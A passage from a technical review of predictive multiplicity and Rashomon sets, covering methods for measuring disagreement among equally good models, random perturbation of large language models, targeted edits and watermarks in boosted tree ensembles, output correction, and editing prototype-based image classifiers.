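The cutoff $m$ strongly affects the score. With $m=0$ in the two-weight model, no direction counts as steep, and the score is the full length of the gradient. That gives 1 for the input (1,0) and 2.83 for (2,2), which ranks them in the wrong order. With $m=2$, both directions count as steep and every score is zero, so only $m=1$ works. In real networks, the directions range gradually from steep to flat, so the best cutoff is less obvious. If $m$ is too low, well-determined predictions look underdetermined, and if it is too high, the score misses real slack. Madras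 and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing $m$. Memory limited their choice, and they note that a higher $m$ might have improved some of their results.

### Comparing the score with retrained networks

To see whether the score tracks underspecification, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of four tabular datasets, changing only the random seed. For every test input, they compared the average score with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions.

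| Dataset | Correlation between score and spread |
|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 0.50 |
| Abalone | 0.76 |
| Wine quality | 0.87 |

The predictions for the diabetes data varied about ten times as much as those for the other datasets, which Madras and colleagues attribute to noisier data. They averaged the score over all 20 networks. Someone with only one network would have a single score, which would probably track the spread less closely.

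They also tested very small networks on a noisy sine curve. The training inputs lay between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, leaving a gap, and the test inputs ranged from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends and much less inside the gap, and the score followed the same pattern. For one of the networks, removing just two steep directions was enough for a random input from outside the training ranges to score higher than a random input from inside them more than 90% of the time. Removing ten directions gave the best result.

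The training data do not determine the curve in the gap, even though the networks disagree little there. A function with an extra bump between 0 and 1 would fit the data just as well. The networks probably agree because they all tend to join the two pieces smoothly, so a low disagreement score partly reflects this shared tendency.

Another test resembles the two-weight example more closely. Madras and colleagues added artificial features to the tabular data, each a weighted average of two existing ones, so a network could rely on either the new feature or the originals. In some test inputs they drew the new feature's value separately, so that each value was ordinary on its own but the combination was new. The score identified these inputs better than three methods that measure the distance to the nearest familiar example, and it still worked fairly well when the artificial features were noisy.

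The results for faces were mixed. In one test, every man in the training photographs wore glasses and no woman did, and the network had to predict gender. It misclassified 98% of the people who broke this pattern. The score can use the gradient of the prediction or the gradient of the loss, taking the smallest value over the possible labels because the true label is unknown. The loss version ranked a person who broke the pattern above one who followed it 77% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple measure of the network's confidence. The prediction version did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, neither version was much better than guessing if glasses were the misleading clue. The prediction version reached 58% when hats were the misleading clue.

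An error rate of 98% suggests that the network relied almost entirely on the glasses. A network that ignored them might fit the training photographs equally well but have quite different weights, so a method limited to weights close to the trained network's could easily miss it.

Finally, Madras and colleagues used the score to decide which images to label. They started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits or clothing, and in each round added ten images from a random pool of 500. Choosing the images with the highest scores gave a lower error rate than choosing at random, and the advantage grew in later rounds. They got this result using only ten steep directions. They compared the method only with random choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works better than simpler ways of finding uncertain images.

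### Disagreement as the capacity of a channel

Equally good networks can also lie far from the trained one, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. To include them, researchers need a way to summarise what many networks predict for the same person. Counting how often the decision changes between networks can exaggerate how much their predictions differ, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.5 cutoff.

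Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure that uses the probabilities themselves. For an input $x$, let $h(x)$ be the list of class probabilities from a model $h$ in the Rashomon set. The measure is

$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\,\inf_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,D_{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big).$$

The distribution $P$ assigns a weight to each model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. For any choice of weights, the centre $q$ is the list of probabilities closest to the models on average. The formula then uses the weights that make this average distance largest.

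In information theory, $C$ is the capacity of a communication channel. Suppose a sender chooses one of the models, and a receiver sees only a class drawn at random from that model's probabilities. $C$ is the largest number of bits that one draw can reveal, on average, about which model the sender chose. If all the models give the same probabilities, the receiver learns nothing, so $C=0$ and the Rashomon Capacity is 1. If there are $c$ classes and each has a model in the set that is certain of it, the sender can choose among just those $c$ models. The draw then identifies the chosen model, so the Rashomon Capacity is $c$.

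With two classes and two models, the capacity is:

| Probability of class A, first model | Probability of class A, second model | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.0002 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

A measure based on decisions would treat all five rows alike. But the capacity is hard to interpret without practice, because even a gap between 0.7 and 0.3 raises it only slightly above its minimum. Hsu and Calmon warn that values above 1.1 can reflect significant differences.

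They also prove that for any one input, at most $c$ models are enough to give the full capacity, however large the Rashomon set is. With two classes, these are the models that assign the lowest and highest probabilities to a given class. The problem is therefore to find these extreme models, which may differ from input to input.

The method starts with a trained network and a chosen person and class. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the network's predicted probability of that class for that person, stopping when the average loss exceeds the limit or the probability exceeds 0.9. This produces a different network for each person and class. The adjustments target one person's prediction, but predictions for other people can change too because the limit applies only to the average loss.

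On data about income, criminal defendants, students and small images, weight perturbation found higher capacities than retraining with up to 100 seeds. The comparison is not entirely even, because on the student data the retrained networks were 62% accurate on average, while the networks that Hsu and Calmon perturbed were 70% accurate. Still, a search aimed at a particular person's prediction should find more extreme values than retraining with arbitrary seeds. Both methods underestimate capacity because neither finds the whole Rashomon set.

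Ordinary retraining can also reveal large conflicts between predictions if there are enough runs. Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 small networks on data about criminal defendants and kept those with a loss below 0.685, when the lowest was 0.68. For one 49-year-old defendant, the predicted probabilities ranged from 0.27 to 0.89, a capacity of about 1.24. If they measured loss in the usual way, always predicting 50% would score 0.693, which is barely worse than these networks, so the wide disagreement is less surprising than the small tolerance suggests.

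### Dropout in a finished network

Perturbing the weights separately for each person is slow. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) present a much faster method in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*. It uses dropout, which normally switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. They apply dropout after training instead, either switching parts off or multiplying them by random numbers close to 1. Each random draw gives a new model, which they keep if its loss is within the tolerance.

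For linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, they prove that a model with dropout stays in the Rashomon set with probability at least

$$1 - (1+\lambda)\frac{pM}{\epsilon},$$

where $p$ is the chance of dropping each weight, $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights, and the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled. Dropping weight $w_i$ costs at most $(1+\lambda)w_i^2$, so the expected cost is at most $(1+\lambda)pM$, and a random cost seldom exceeds its average many times over. With $\lambda=0$, $M=1$, $p=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, at least 90% of the models qualify.

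Their guarantee for deeper networks is much weaker. It includes the factor $(k\alpha+1)^K-1$, where $k$ is the width of the widest layer, $\alpha$ is the variance of the random multipliers and $K$ is the number of layers of weights. This factor is about 360,000 for the widest layer and strongest noise in their main experiments. The theory therefore does little to explain why the method works in practice, so the direct check on the loss is essential.

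A random step may barely change the loss because most directions are flat. If 3,000 of a network's 1.37 million directions are steep, a random step has on average only about 0.2% of its squared length in them. Random sampling can therefore usually find a nearly flat step without calculating the Hessian, although a steep enough direction can still raise the loss substantially even if it accounts for a small share of the step.

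Hsu, Li and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on six financial and medical datasets. At the same loss tolerance, dropout usually found more disagreement than retraining. On the bank marketing and mammography data, dropout found substantial ambiguity where retraining found almost none. Weight perturbation found the most. Per model, dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and over 1,000 times faster than weight perturbation.

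They also applied dropout to a network that finds people in photographs. The altered networks had the same overall precision to within 0.5%, but they drew different boxes around people and gave the boxes different confidence scores.

Dropout produces only models close to one trained network. Hsu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can therefore find more disagreement than dropout when the class of models is very large. They suggest training a few networks from different seeds and applying dropout to each. They also propose using dropout to choose between equally accurate networks. Among five networks trained on the same income data, one had clearly less disagreement around it than the others. But the five share the same data and design, so they belong to essentially the same Rashomon set, and the differences show how much each estimate depends on where the search began.

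### Searching for models that use different genes

A more direct approach is to penalise a new model for resembling the ones already found. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, did this with METABRIC, a breast tumour dataset that includes the activity of many genes. Biologists sometimes train a network on such data and treat the genes it relies on most as clues about the disease. This inference is convincing only if equally good networks rely on the same genes.

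Chak and Anderson first trained ten networks in the ordinary way, and their test accuracy averaged 80.4%. For each network, they listed the 25 genes with the largest input weights. The ten lists contained only 65 different genes, and nine genes appeared in every list. A researcher could easily conclude that the data single out those nine genes.

They then trained three more networks, one after another, each with a penalty for ranking a gene highly if an earlier network in the sequence had it in its top 25. The sequence began with a separate ordinary network rather than one of the ten, which Chak and Anderson describe as an oversight.

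| Network | Test accuracy | Main loss | Sparsity loss | Clustering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten ordinary runs | 80.4% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| New network 1 | 82.2% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| New network 2 | 78.2% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| New network 3 | 80.6% | 0.18 | 2.06 | 0.15 |

The top-25 lists of the three new networks did not overlap, so together they contained 75 genes. Of these, 26 also appeared in the top 25 of at least one of the ten ordinary runs, which contradicts Chak and Anderson's conclusion that the new lists were "entirely disjoint" from the ordinary ones. The third network also did far worse on the sparsity loss, which discourages a network from using many genes, so it does not really belong among the near-optimal models for the full training objective.

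No gene is in more than one of the three new lists, so each of the nine genes that all ten ordinary runs agreed on is missing from at least two of those lists. Even without the third network, each of the nine is missing from the list of at least one network that fits about as well as the ordinary runs.

Runs with different seeds can therefore agree because the training method favors certain solutions, as happens in the two-weight model when every run starts at (0,0). Estimates based on seeds can greatly underestimate the range of solutions that fit the data.

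The study does not show how much the networks' predictions differ. Genes often vary together, so networks that rely on different but closely related genes could still give nearly every patient the same prediction. Input weights are also only a rough guide to importance, because later layers can amplify or cancel them. In the language-model experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a penalty on similar predictions made each model worse. Penalising similar gene lists may reduce accuracy less, because the predictions can stay the same.

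Li, Barnard and Deng argue in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* that a good search should return a small set of near-optimal models that rely on different features.

### Random changes to large language models

For large language models, even a blind search finds many different behaviours nearby. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add a small random number to every weight of a finished model and test the result on a particular task. They define the solution density as

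$$\delta(a) = \Pr\big[\,s(\theta+\eta) \ge s(\theta)+a\,\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of original weights, $s$ is the score on the task, $a$ is the required improvement and $\eta$ is the random change. In these measurements, the change to each weight had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.005$.

They used models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and made 500 random changes to each. The share of altered models that did at least as well as the original rose sharply with size:

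| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown, reaching a target number by arithmetic | 8% | 60% |

These figures include ties, where the changed model only matches the original's score. If a random change affected individual answers but not the model's underlying ability, it would match or beat the original about half the time by luck. Much of the increase may therefore come from larger models tolerating the noise better. But Gan and Isola found that density also increased with size when they required a real improvement, such as five percentage points.

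Researchers have also used random parameter changes as a training method. In their main experiments, they made 5,000 altered copies of a model, scored each on 200 training examples, kept the best 50 and took a majority vote of their answers. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K test questions from 79.8% to 87.1%. Voting accounts for part of such gains, but with a smaller model, the single best copy also did substantially better than the original.

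Better reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate analysis of the same 3-billion-parameter model with a stricter answer checker, the vote was correct on 86.7% of the questions. For 19.0% of all questions, the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and for another 12.3% it had the wrong answer, so most of the gain under this checker came from formatting.

The altered models were mostly specialists, in that the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and measured how closely the rankings matched. The rankings matched less closely for larger original models.

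The training loss can be flat despite this because it averages over many kinds of text. Suppose half the examples are mathematics and half are stories. A step that lowers the loss on mathematics by 0.1 and raises it on stories by 0.1 leaves the average unchanged, so the overall loss is flat in that direction even though the loss on each task changes. A small experiment by Gan and Isola supports this explanation. When they trained a network on several types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations of a line, but when they trained it only on straight lines, nearby networks all behaved much the same.

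However, Gan and Isola select the altered models by their score on a task, not by whether they match the original's training loss. Some may predict ordinary text much worse than the original does, which would put them outside any reasonable Rashomon set. The 64% is therefore not a measure of slack. Measuring slack would require computing each altered model's loss on data like the original training data, discarding the models whose loss exceeds a set tolerance, and measuring how much the rest differ.

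## Editing boosted trees after training

Random changes to a large model alter many behaviours at once. A targeted edit is meant to change a trained model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. For a tree ensemble, the simplest such edit changes the prediction for one input while keeping every prediction on the training data the same. If the tree shapes stay fixed, we can calculate whether such an edit exists and what else it would change.

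### The smallest change to the leaf values

An ensemble's predictions on the training data are $Zv$, where $v$ lists the leaf values and $Z$ records which leaves each example reaches. Let $z$ be the same kind of record for the input to be edited, and let $t$ be the desired change in its prediction. For a classifier, $t$ is a change in the score that the model converts to a probability. The change to the leaf values, $\delta$, must satisfy

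$$Z\delta = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad z\cdot\delta = t.$$

Usually many edits satisfy both conditions. The one with the smallest sum of squares is

$$\delta = t\,\frac{Pz}{z^{\top}Pz},$$

where $P$ projects onto the null space of $Z$. In other words, $Pz$ is what remains of $z$ after subtracting the part that is a weighted sum of the training rows. That part has no effect here, because any $\delta$ with $Z\delta=0$ is perpendicular to it. The most economical edit therefore points along $Pz$, and dividing by $z^{\top}Pz$ gives it the right size.

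The edit also changes the prediction for any other input, with record $z'$, by

$$t\,\frac{z'^{\top}Pz}{z^{\top}Pz}.$$

This is zero for every training example, but it need not be zero for anything else.

Take again the model with two trees and leaf values $a=(0,1)$ and $b=(1,2)$, which has training data only in the cells (0,0) and (1,1). To raise the prediction in cell (0,1) from 2 to 4, set $t=2$. That cell has $z=(1,0,0,1)$, so $Pz = (0.5,-0.5,-0.5,0.5)$ and $z^{\top}Pz = 1$. The edit is

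$$\delta = (1,-1,-1,1),$$

which gives the leaf values $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,3)$. The training predictions are still 1 and 3, and cell (0,1) now gets 4. But the prediction in cell (1,0) falls from 2 to 0.

A larger or more complex edit would not avoid this side effect, because the predictions in the two empty cells must sum to 4 as long as the fit is perfect. The edit succeeds by every measure that uses the training data, and an in-distribution test would not reveal the side effect either.

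### When no such edit exists

To protect the prediction in cell (1,0), a developer can add its record to $Z$ as an extra row. Then $Pz$ becomes zero for cell (0,1), so no edit is possible. Each protected input removes one dimension from the null space, unless the existing rows already determine its prediction.

An exact edit is impossible whenever $z$ is a weighted sum of the training rows. This can happen even when no training example reaches the same combination of leaves. If $Pz$ is tiny but not zero, an exact edit exists, but the leaf values have to change a lot. The length of $\delta$ is $|t|/\sqrt{z^{\top}Pz}$, so if $z^{\top}Pz = 0.01$, changing one prediction by 1 requires a $\delta$ of length 10.

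The developer can instead accept a slightly worse fit. Suppose one of 1,000 training examples falls in cell (0,1), none fall in (1,0), and the model fits all 1,000 perfectly. An edit that lowers the prediction in cell (1,0) by 2 and raises the prediction in cell (0,1) by 2 then adds only $2^2/1000 = 0.004$ to the mean squared error.

Adding a tree to the ensemble can remove the side effect. The new tree could split on both features and output 2 in cell (0,1) and 0 in the other three cells. Most boosting programs add trees when they continue training on new data. But an edit made this way is easy to undo, because a tree that outputs zero for nearly every ordinary input is easy to spot, and deleting it barely reduces accuracy.

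### Updating the existing trees

In Chung, Lao and Zhao (2026), in *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, the edit is a watermark, a set of unusual responses that lets the owner of a model recognise a copy of it. They point out that someone could remove a watermark stored in added trees by pruning the trees that contribute least. They therefore update the existing trees in place, using new examples that carry the desired labels:

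1. Calculate the residuals of the new examples, given the output of the earlier trees.
2. Work down the next tree from the top, checking at each node whether the current split is still the best one.
3. If another split is now better, retrain the part of the tree below that node. Otherwise keep the split.
4. Recalculate the leaf values, update the predictions and move on to the next tree.

The order matters because an update to one tree changes the targets of the later ones. In the earlier house-price example, raising the first tree's output from $30,000 to $40,000 cuts the second tree's target from $20,000 to $10,000. It also changes the targets of all other houses in the same leaf of the first tree. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) compares this effect to a snowball, because leaves that have already changed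 a lot tend to change further.

Unlike the formula for $\delta$, the in-place update can change the model's predictions on the training data. It also doesn't guarantee that the updated model will predict the new labels. Repeating the new examples more often makes the model more likely to predict those labels but can reduce its accuracy.

### How well the watermarks held

Chung and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which inputs to relabel:

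- **Low confidence:** correctly classified inputs about which the model is least sure.
- **Outliers:** correctly classified inputs far from the centre of any cluster.
- **Cluster centres:** typical inputs, whose neighbours also go into the update with their correct labels to keep the change small.
- **Existing errors:** inputs that the model already gets wrong, which receive a different wrong label.

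There are often too few existing errors for this last choice, especially in the training data. The others are easier to compare. These figures are averages over six datasets for the largest watermarks, with inputs from outside the training data. The ranges cover two rules for picking the final inputs from a list of candidates.

| Inputs | Responses embedded | Of these, still present after further training |
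|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 93–95% | 84–89% |
| Outliers | 86% | 77% |
| Random | 80–85% | 68–74% |

The further training used ordinary, correctly labelled examples. On a dataset of printed letters, it left 70–88% of the low-confidence responses in place but only 19–24% of those for outliers.

That may seem surprising, since sparse regions should have more slack. Chung and colleagues suggest that outliers stop being isolated when the watermark includes too many of them. Outliers may also require a larger change. If a model is confident about an outlier, $t$ has to be large, whereas a small change can flip the label of an input near the boundary between two classes.

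Smaller watermarks were easier to embed when the inputs were new to the model. At the two smaller sizes, the update embedded at least 98% of the low-confidence responses. With inputs from the training data, it embedded only 77–81% at the smallest size, even though it repeated each relabelled example five times. Some of these percentages come from very few inputs. Chung and colleagues give the watermark sizes as 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the training set, but the settings in their appendix and the fractions in their results imply half those sizes. For one set of handwritten digits, the smallest watermark seems to have had only two inputs.

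The loss in accuracy is harder to judge because the published tables multiply accuracy by the share of responses embedded and omit the model before watermarking. Where every response was embedded, the product equals the accuracy. On pendigits, another set of handwritten digits, accuracy was about 97% with small watermarks and 96% with the largest. On Avila, which has 12 classes, it fell from 99.8% to about 95–96%.

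Overall accuracy can also hide side effects. Chung and colleagues left half of the candidates unchanged, so their results show how the edit affected similar inputs. On a wine-quality dataset, they relabelled 25 low-confidence training examples and left 24 others alone. Dividing the reported figures by the embedding rate shows that the updated model misclassified eight to ten of those 24, all of which the original model had classified correctly. Its test accuracy was around 65%, about the same as with a much smaller watermark. When the candidates were cluster centres instead, predictions changed for at most two of the 24 left alone, perhaps because the update included correctly labelled neighbours. On the other five datasets, no predictions changed for the untouched low-confidence candidates in the same test.

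### Adding a response and removing it again

*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same update to add and delete training examples. To delete an example, the method subtracts its contribution from the totals stored at each node instead of adding it.

They tested this with a backdoor, in which a fixed pattern in the input, called a trigger, makes the model return the label an attacker chose. They started with a clean model, added examples containing the trigger, and then deleted those examples. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test inputs and the share of triggered inputs that got the attacker's label.

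| Dataset | Accuracy: before, added, removed | Attacker's label: before, added, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 96.2%, 95.9%, 95.8% | 8.9%, 100%, 9.7% |
| Pendigits | 96.1%, 96.5%, 96.5% | 4.0%, 100%, 5.6% |
| Letters | 93.9%, 93.6%, 93.8% | 1.4%, 100%, 3.5% |
| Forest cover | 78.4%, 78.4%, 78.4% | 47.8%, 100%, 51.7% |

This is the clearest case of a targeted edit to boosted trees. The edit removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, though the attacker's label remained 0.8 to 3.9 points more common than in the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than half a percentage point. A trigger is probably easy to remove because, if the pattern seldom occurs in the clean data, few ordinary examples constrain the model's response to it.

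Lin and colleagues avoid much of the retraining by keeping splits that are no longer quite the best. When they added or deleted up to 1% of the data, the new best split had usually ranked second before the change. They therefore keep the current split if it still ranks in the top 10% of the candidates. On a dataset with 5.5 million training examples, deleting one example took 3.4 seconds and deleting 1% took 81 seconds. Training a new model with LightGBM, a popular boosting program, took 211 seconds.

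Editing aims for a new prediction chosen in advance, but other work on deletion mostly has a different goal. *FUTURE* (2025) aims to remove the information in chosen examples from tree ensembles without harming performance on the remaining examples. *SecureCut* (2023) extends deletion to whole features, for boosted trees that several organisations train together. In both cases, the natural standard is a model trained without the deleted data, whatever that model predicts.

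No published study seems to have tested whether slack predicts if an edit to a tree ensemble will succeed. For leaf values, a direct test would calculate $z^{\top}Pz$ for each chosen input before an update, then compare the edits that worked with those that failed or had side effects. The trigger and watermark results are consistent with slack playing a role, but they don't separate its effect from the effects of the size of the change or the model's initial confidence.

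### Changing labels and retraining

An older approach is to change the training data and train the model again. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) aimed to find the training examples that matter most to a single prediction. For each of 100 test inputs per dataset, they ranked the training examples by estimated influence. They then changed the labels of the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% to one chosen label, retrained the model and measured how much the loss at the test input rose.

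The experiments used four boosting programs and 22 datasets. On the 13 smaller datasets, LeafRefit, which Sharchilev and colleagues introduced in 2018, produced the best ranking. It keeps the shape of every tree, recalculates the leaf values after a change to one training example, and carries the effects through to later trees. Rankings based on how many leaves a training example shares with the test input also did well. All the methods beat a random choice of labels.

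This is a fairly imprecise way to edit a model. On the COMPAS data, 2% of the training set is about 99 people, and changing all their labels to alter one person's prediction could easily affect other people's predictions. Brophy and colleagues measured only the loss at the target, so their experiment doesn't estimate the side effects.

They did find one reason to expect side effects from retraining. Removing a single example could change the shapes of the trees, and therefore which training examples shared leaves with the test input. Ranking examples by retraining without each one in turn identified the most influential single example, by definition. But removing the two top-ranked examples changed the target's loss less, on average, than removing only the first. Methods that assumed fixed tree shapes were better at finding a group of influential examples.

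This is a practical reason to edit leaf values directly. While the tree shapes stay fixed, the developer can calculate in advance how an edit will change the prediction at any input. Changing the shapes also changes $Z$, which invalidates that calculation.

### Correcting predictions instead of parameters

Another option is to correct the trained model's output without changing the model. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) did this in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* to make equally good models agree. They approximated a Rashomon set with the best 25 models from a pool that included random forests, boosted trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. They decided which predictions to change using labelled validation data kept separate from the training and test data.

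The most local method, local patching, uses the validation examples nearest to a new input. If a model's errors on these neighbours mostly have the same sign, the method shifts the model's prediction for the new input by the average of the errors with that sign. It cancels the shift if applying the same shift to the neighbours would increase their squared error.

Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. It collects the validation examples for which one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's, and uses the labels to find out which model does worse there. It then shifts that model's predictions by

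$$\lambda(\bar{y}-\bar{f}) + (1-\lambda)(\bar{c}-\bar{f}),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the model's average prediction on those examples, $\bar{y}$ is the share of positive labels, and $\bar{c}$ is the average prediction of all 25 models. If these are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the shift is −0.25. The method keeps the correction only if it reduces the squared error by a set amount, and applies the same shift to new inputs on which the two models disagree in the same direction. It then repeats the process with other pairs.

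The table gives changes relative to the plain average of the uncorrected models. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs.

| Dataset | Patching: accuracy | Patching: disagreement | Reconciliation: accuracy | Reconciliation: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5% | −40% | +0.3% | −99.7% |
| COMPAS | −1.8% | −19% | −0.7% | −99.8% |
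| Moving house | −0.8% | −21% | +1.0% | −90.5% |
| Travel time | −4.2% | −22% | +2.6% | −96.1% |

Haghighat and colleagues suspect that patching lost accuracy because they used only five neighbours. The rule can also overshoot. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for all five neighbours, and four of them are positive. The average positive error is 0.5, so the patched prediction is 1. This lowers the squared error on the neighbours from 0.25 to 0.20, and the method accepts the patch if its threshold for one-sided errors is below 80%. A prediction of 0.8 would have lowered the error further, to 0.16.

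They also tried correcting outliers, meaning examples whose labels strongly contradict the good models' average prediction. They flipped those labels and retrained. This did not reliably reduce disagreement on its own, and combining it with reconciliation left more disagreement than reconciliation alone on all four datasets.

Correcting outputs avoids the trade-off between cells (0,1) and (1,0), because it does not change shared leaf values. But the developer has to keep the correction rules, and patching also requires keeping the validation data. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to imitate the corrected predictions. If that model is a tree ensemble, its predictions will again share leaves, so a local correction could affect other predictions.

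Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a prediction is right when the input is unfamiliar. The shift made by reconciliation depends on which models disagree and in which direction, not on how close the new input is to a labelled example. Reconciliation could therefore make the models agree on an input even when the data give no reason to prefer one prediction over another. Haghighat and colleagues tested only on data from the same source as the training examples, so their results do not cover unfamiliar inputs.

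## Editing image and particle-physics classifiers

A developer can calculate in advance what a change to a neural network's last layer will do if everything else stays fixed, as with the leaf values of a tree ensemble. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) uses this to let people correct an image classifier by switching to another near-optimal last layer. If the flaw is in an earlier layer, the developer has to change that layer, and the side effects are much harder to calculate.

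### Classifying an image by its parts

A prototypical-part network compares an image with small patches of training images, called prototypes or parts. Each part belongs to one class. In a bird classifier, for example, one part might be the beak of an auklet. The network works in three steps:

1. The backbone, an ordinary image-recognition network, converts each region of the image into a list of numbers.
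2. For each part $j$, the network finds the most similar region of the image and records the similarity, $g_j(x)$.
3. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{j \in c} w_j\, g_j(x).$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. If an image matches two auklet parts with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and those parts have weights of 5 and 4, they add 0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.9 to the auklet score.

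Users can look at the parts and easily notice one that shows only background. Fixing the problem is harder because it usually means retraining the network with an extra penalty, and several rounds of this can take days.

### The set of near-optimal last layers

Donnelly and colleagues keep the backbone and the parts fixed and vary only the weights $w$. Training the last layer is then a form of logistic regression, whose loss has a single valley. They find the best weights, $w^*$, and use the Hessian $H$ at that point to approximate the set of weights whose loss is at most $\theta$:

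$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*) \le \theta - L(w^*).$$

This is an ellipsoid, like the one for leaf values, but only approximately, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. In most of the experiments, $\theta$ is 1.1 times the lowest loss.

Allowing each part to count only towards its own class keeps the Hessian small. With 200 classes and ten parts per class, it has 2,000 rows instead of 400,000. At four bytes per entry, that reduces the memory from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.)

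To forbid part $j$, the program keeps only the models in the ellipsoid with $w_j = 0$. These form a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can go on to forbid more parts. The cheapest way to remove part $j$ raises the approximate loss by

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

If this is more than the tolerance allows, no model in the set can do without the part.

Suppose two parts usually respond to the same images, their weights are both 1 in the best model, and the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5. Also raising the second weight to 1.9 cuts the increase to 0.095. If the lowest loss is 1 and the tolerance is 10%, only the model with both changes qualifies. Similarly, when Donnelly and colleagues removed one part from a bird classifier, the weight of another part of the same class rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

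A user can also require a part to have at least a certain weight. The models that meet this requirement form a region of the ellipsoid that is not an ellipsoid, so the program handles removals first. It then searches for the lowest-loss weights that meet all the requirements and checks whether their loss is within the tolerance.

### Speed and accuracy

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method, called Proto-RSet, on datasets of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Tuning each original network took 72 hours of GPU time. Building the set then took less than 20 minutes, and finding a model after each removal took at most a few seconds.

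They removed up to 100 randomly chosen parts, one after another. Test accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in all 18 combinations of dataset and backbone. Simply setting the weights of the removed parts to zero reduced accuracy. Forbidding the parts and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy, according to the paper's text, but took much longer, so the set's main advantage over that method is speed.

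Accuracy also held up when they required up to 100 random parts to have at least an average weight. They stopped early if no further part could meet the requirement. The appendix gives the number of early stops as "n times", an unfilled placeholder, so it is unclear how often the set ran out of suitable models.

The paper's guarantee applies only to the approximate loss on the training data, although the paper describes performance itself as guaranteed. Tests on new images support the broader claim, but those images come from the same distribution as the training data.

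### Removing coloured squares

In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training image of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They left the other 100 species and all validation and test images unchanged. The resulting network had 1,509 parts, 27 of which clearly showed a square.

They then asked people recruited online to remove the parts that focused on squares. Of the 51 who finished, they kept the 31 who found at least three of the 27 parts and removed at most two parts from images without squares. These participants removed 80.8 parts on average and took 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing time. The table compares this with other ways of removing the same parts. ProtoPDebug is an earlier method that retrains the network with a penalty for using forbidden parts.

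| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Setting weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retraining the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Retraining the last layer did nearly as well on these two measures, but the penalty it uses doesn't force the weights of forbidden parts to zero. In their other experiments, those parts still had some influence after retraining.

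The validation images had no squares, so these accuracy figures show that the edit did little harm, but not that it stopped the network from relying on squares. A stress test could have tested this by putting one species' square on a picture of another. Donnelly and colleagues instead counted the parts that still focused on squares after one participant's changes, and found 0.5% with Proto-RSet and 6.3% with ProtoPDebug.

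### When no model meets the request

Donnelly and colleagues also used the method on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 parts, ten either showed something other than the lesion or duplicated another part. They removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that every model in the set required the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

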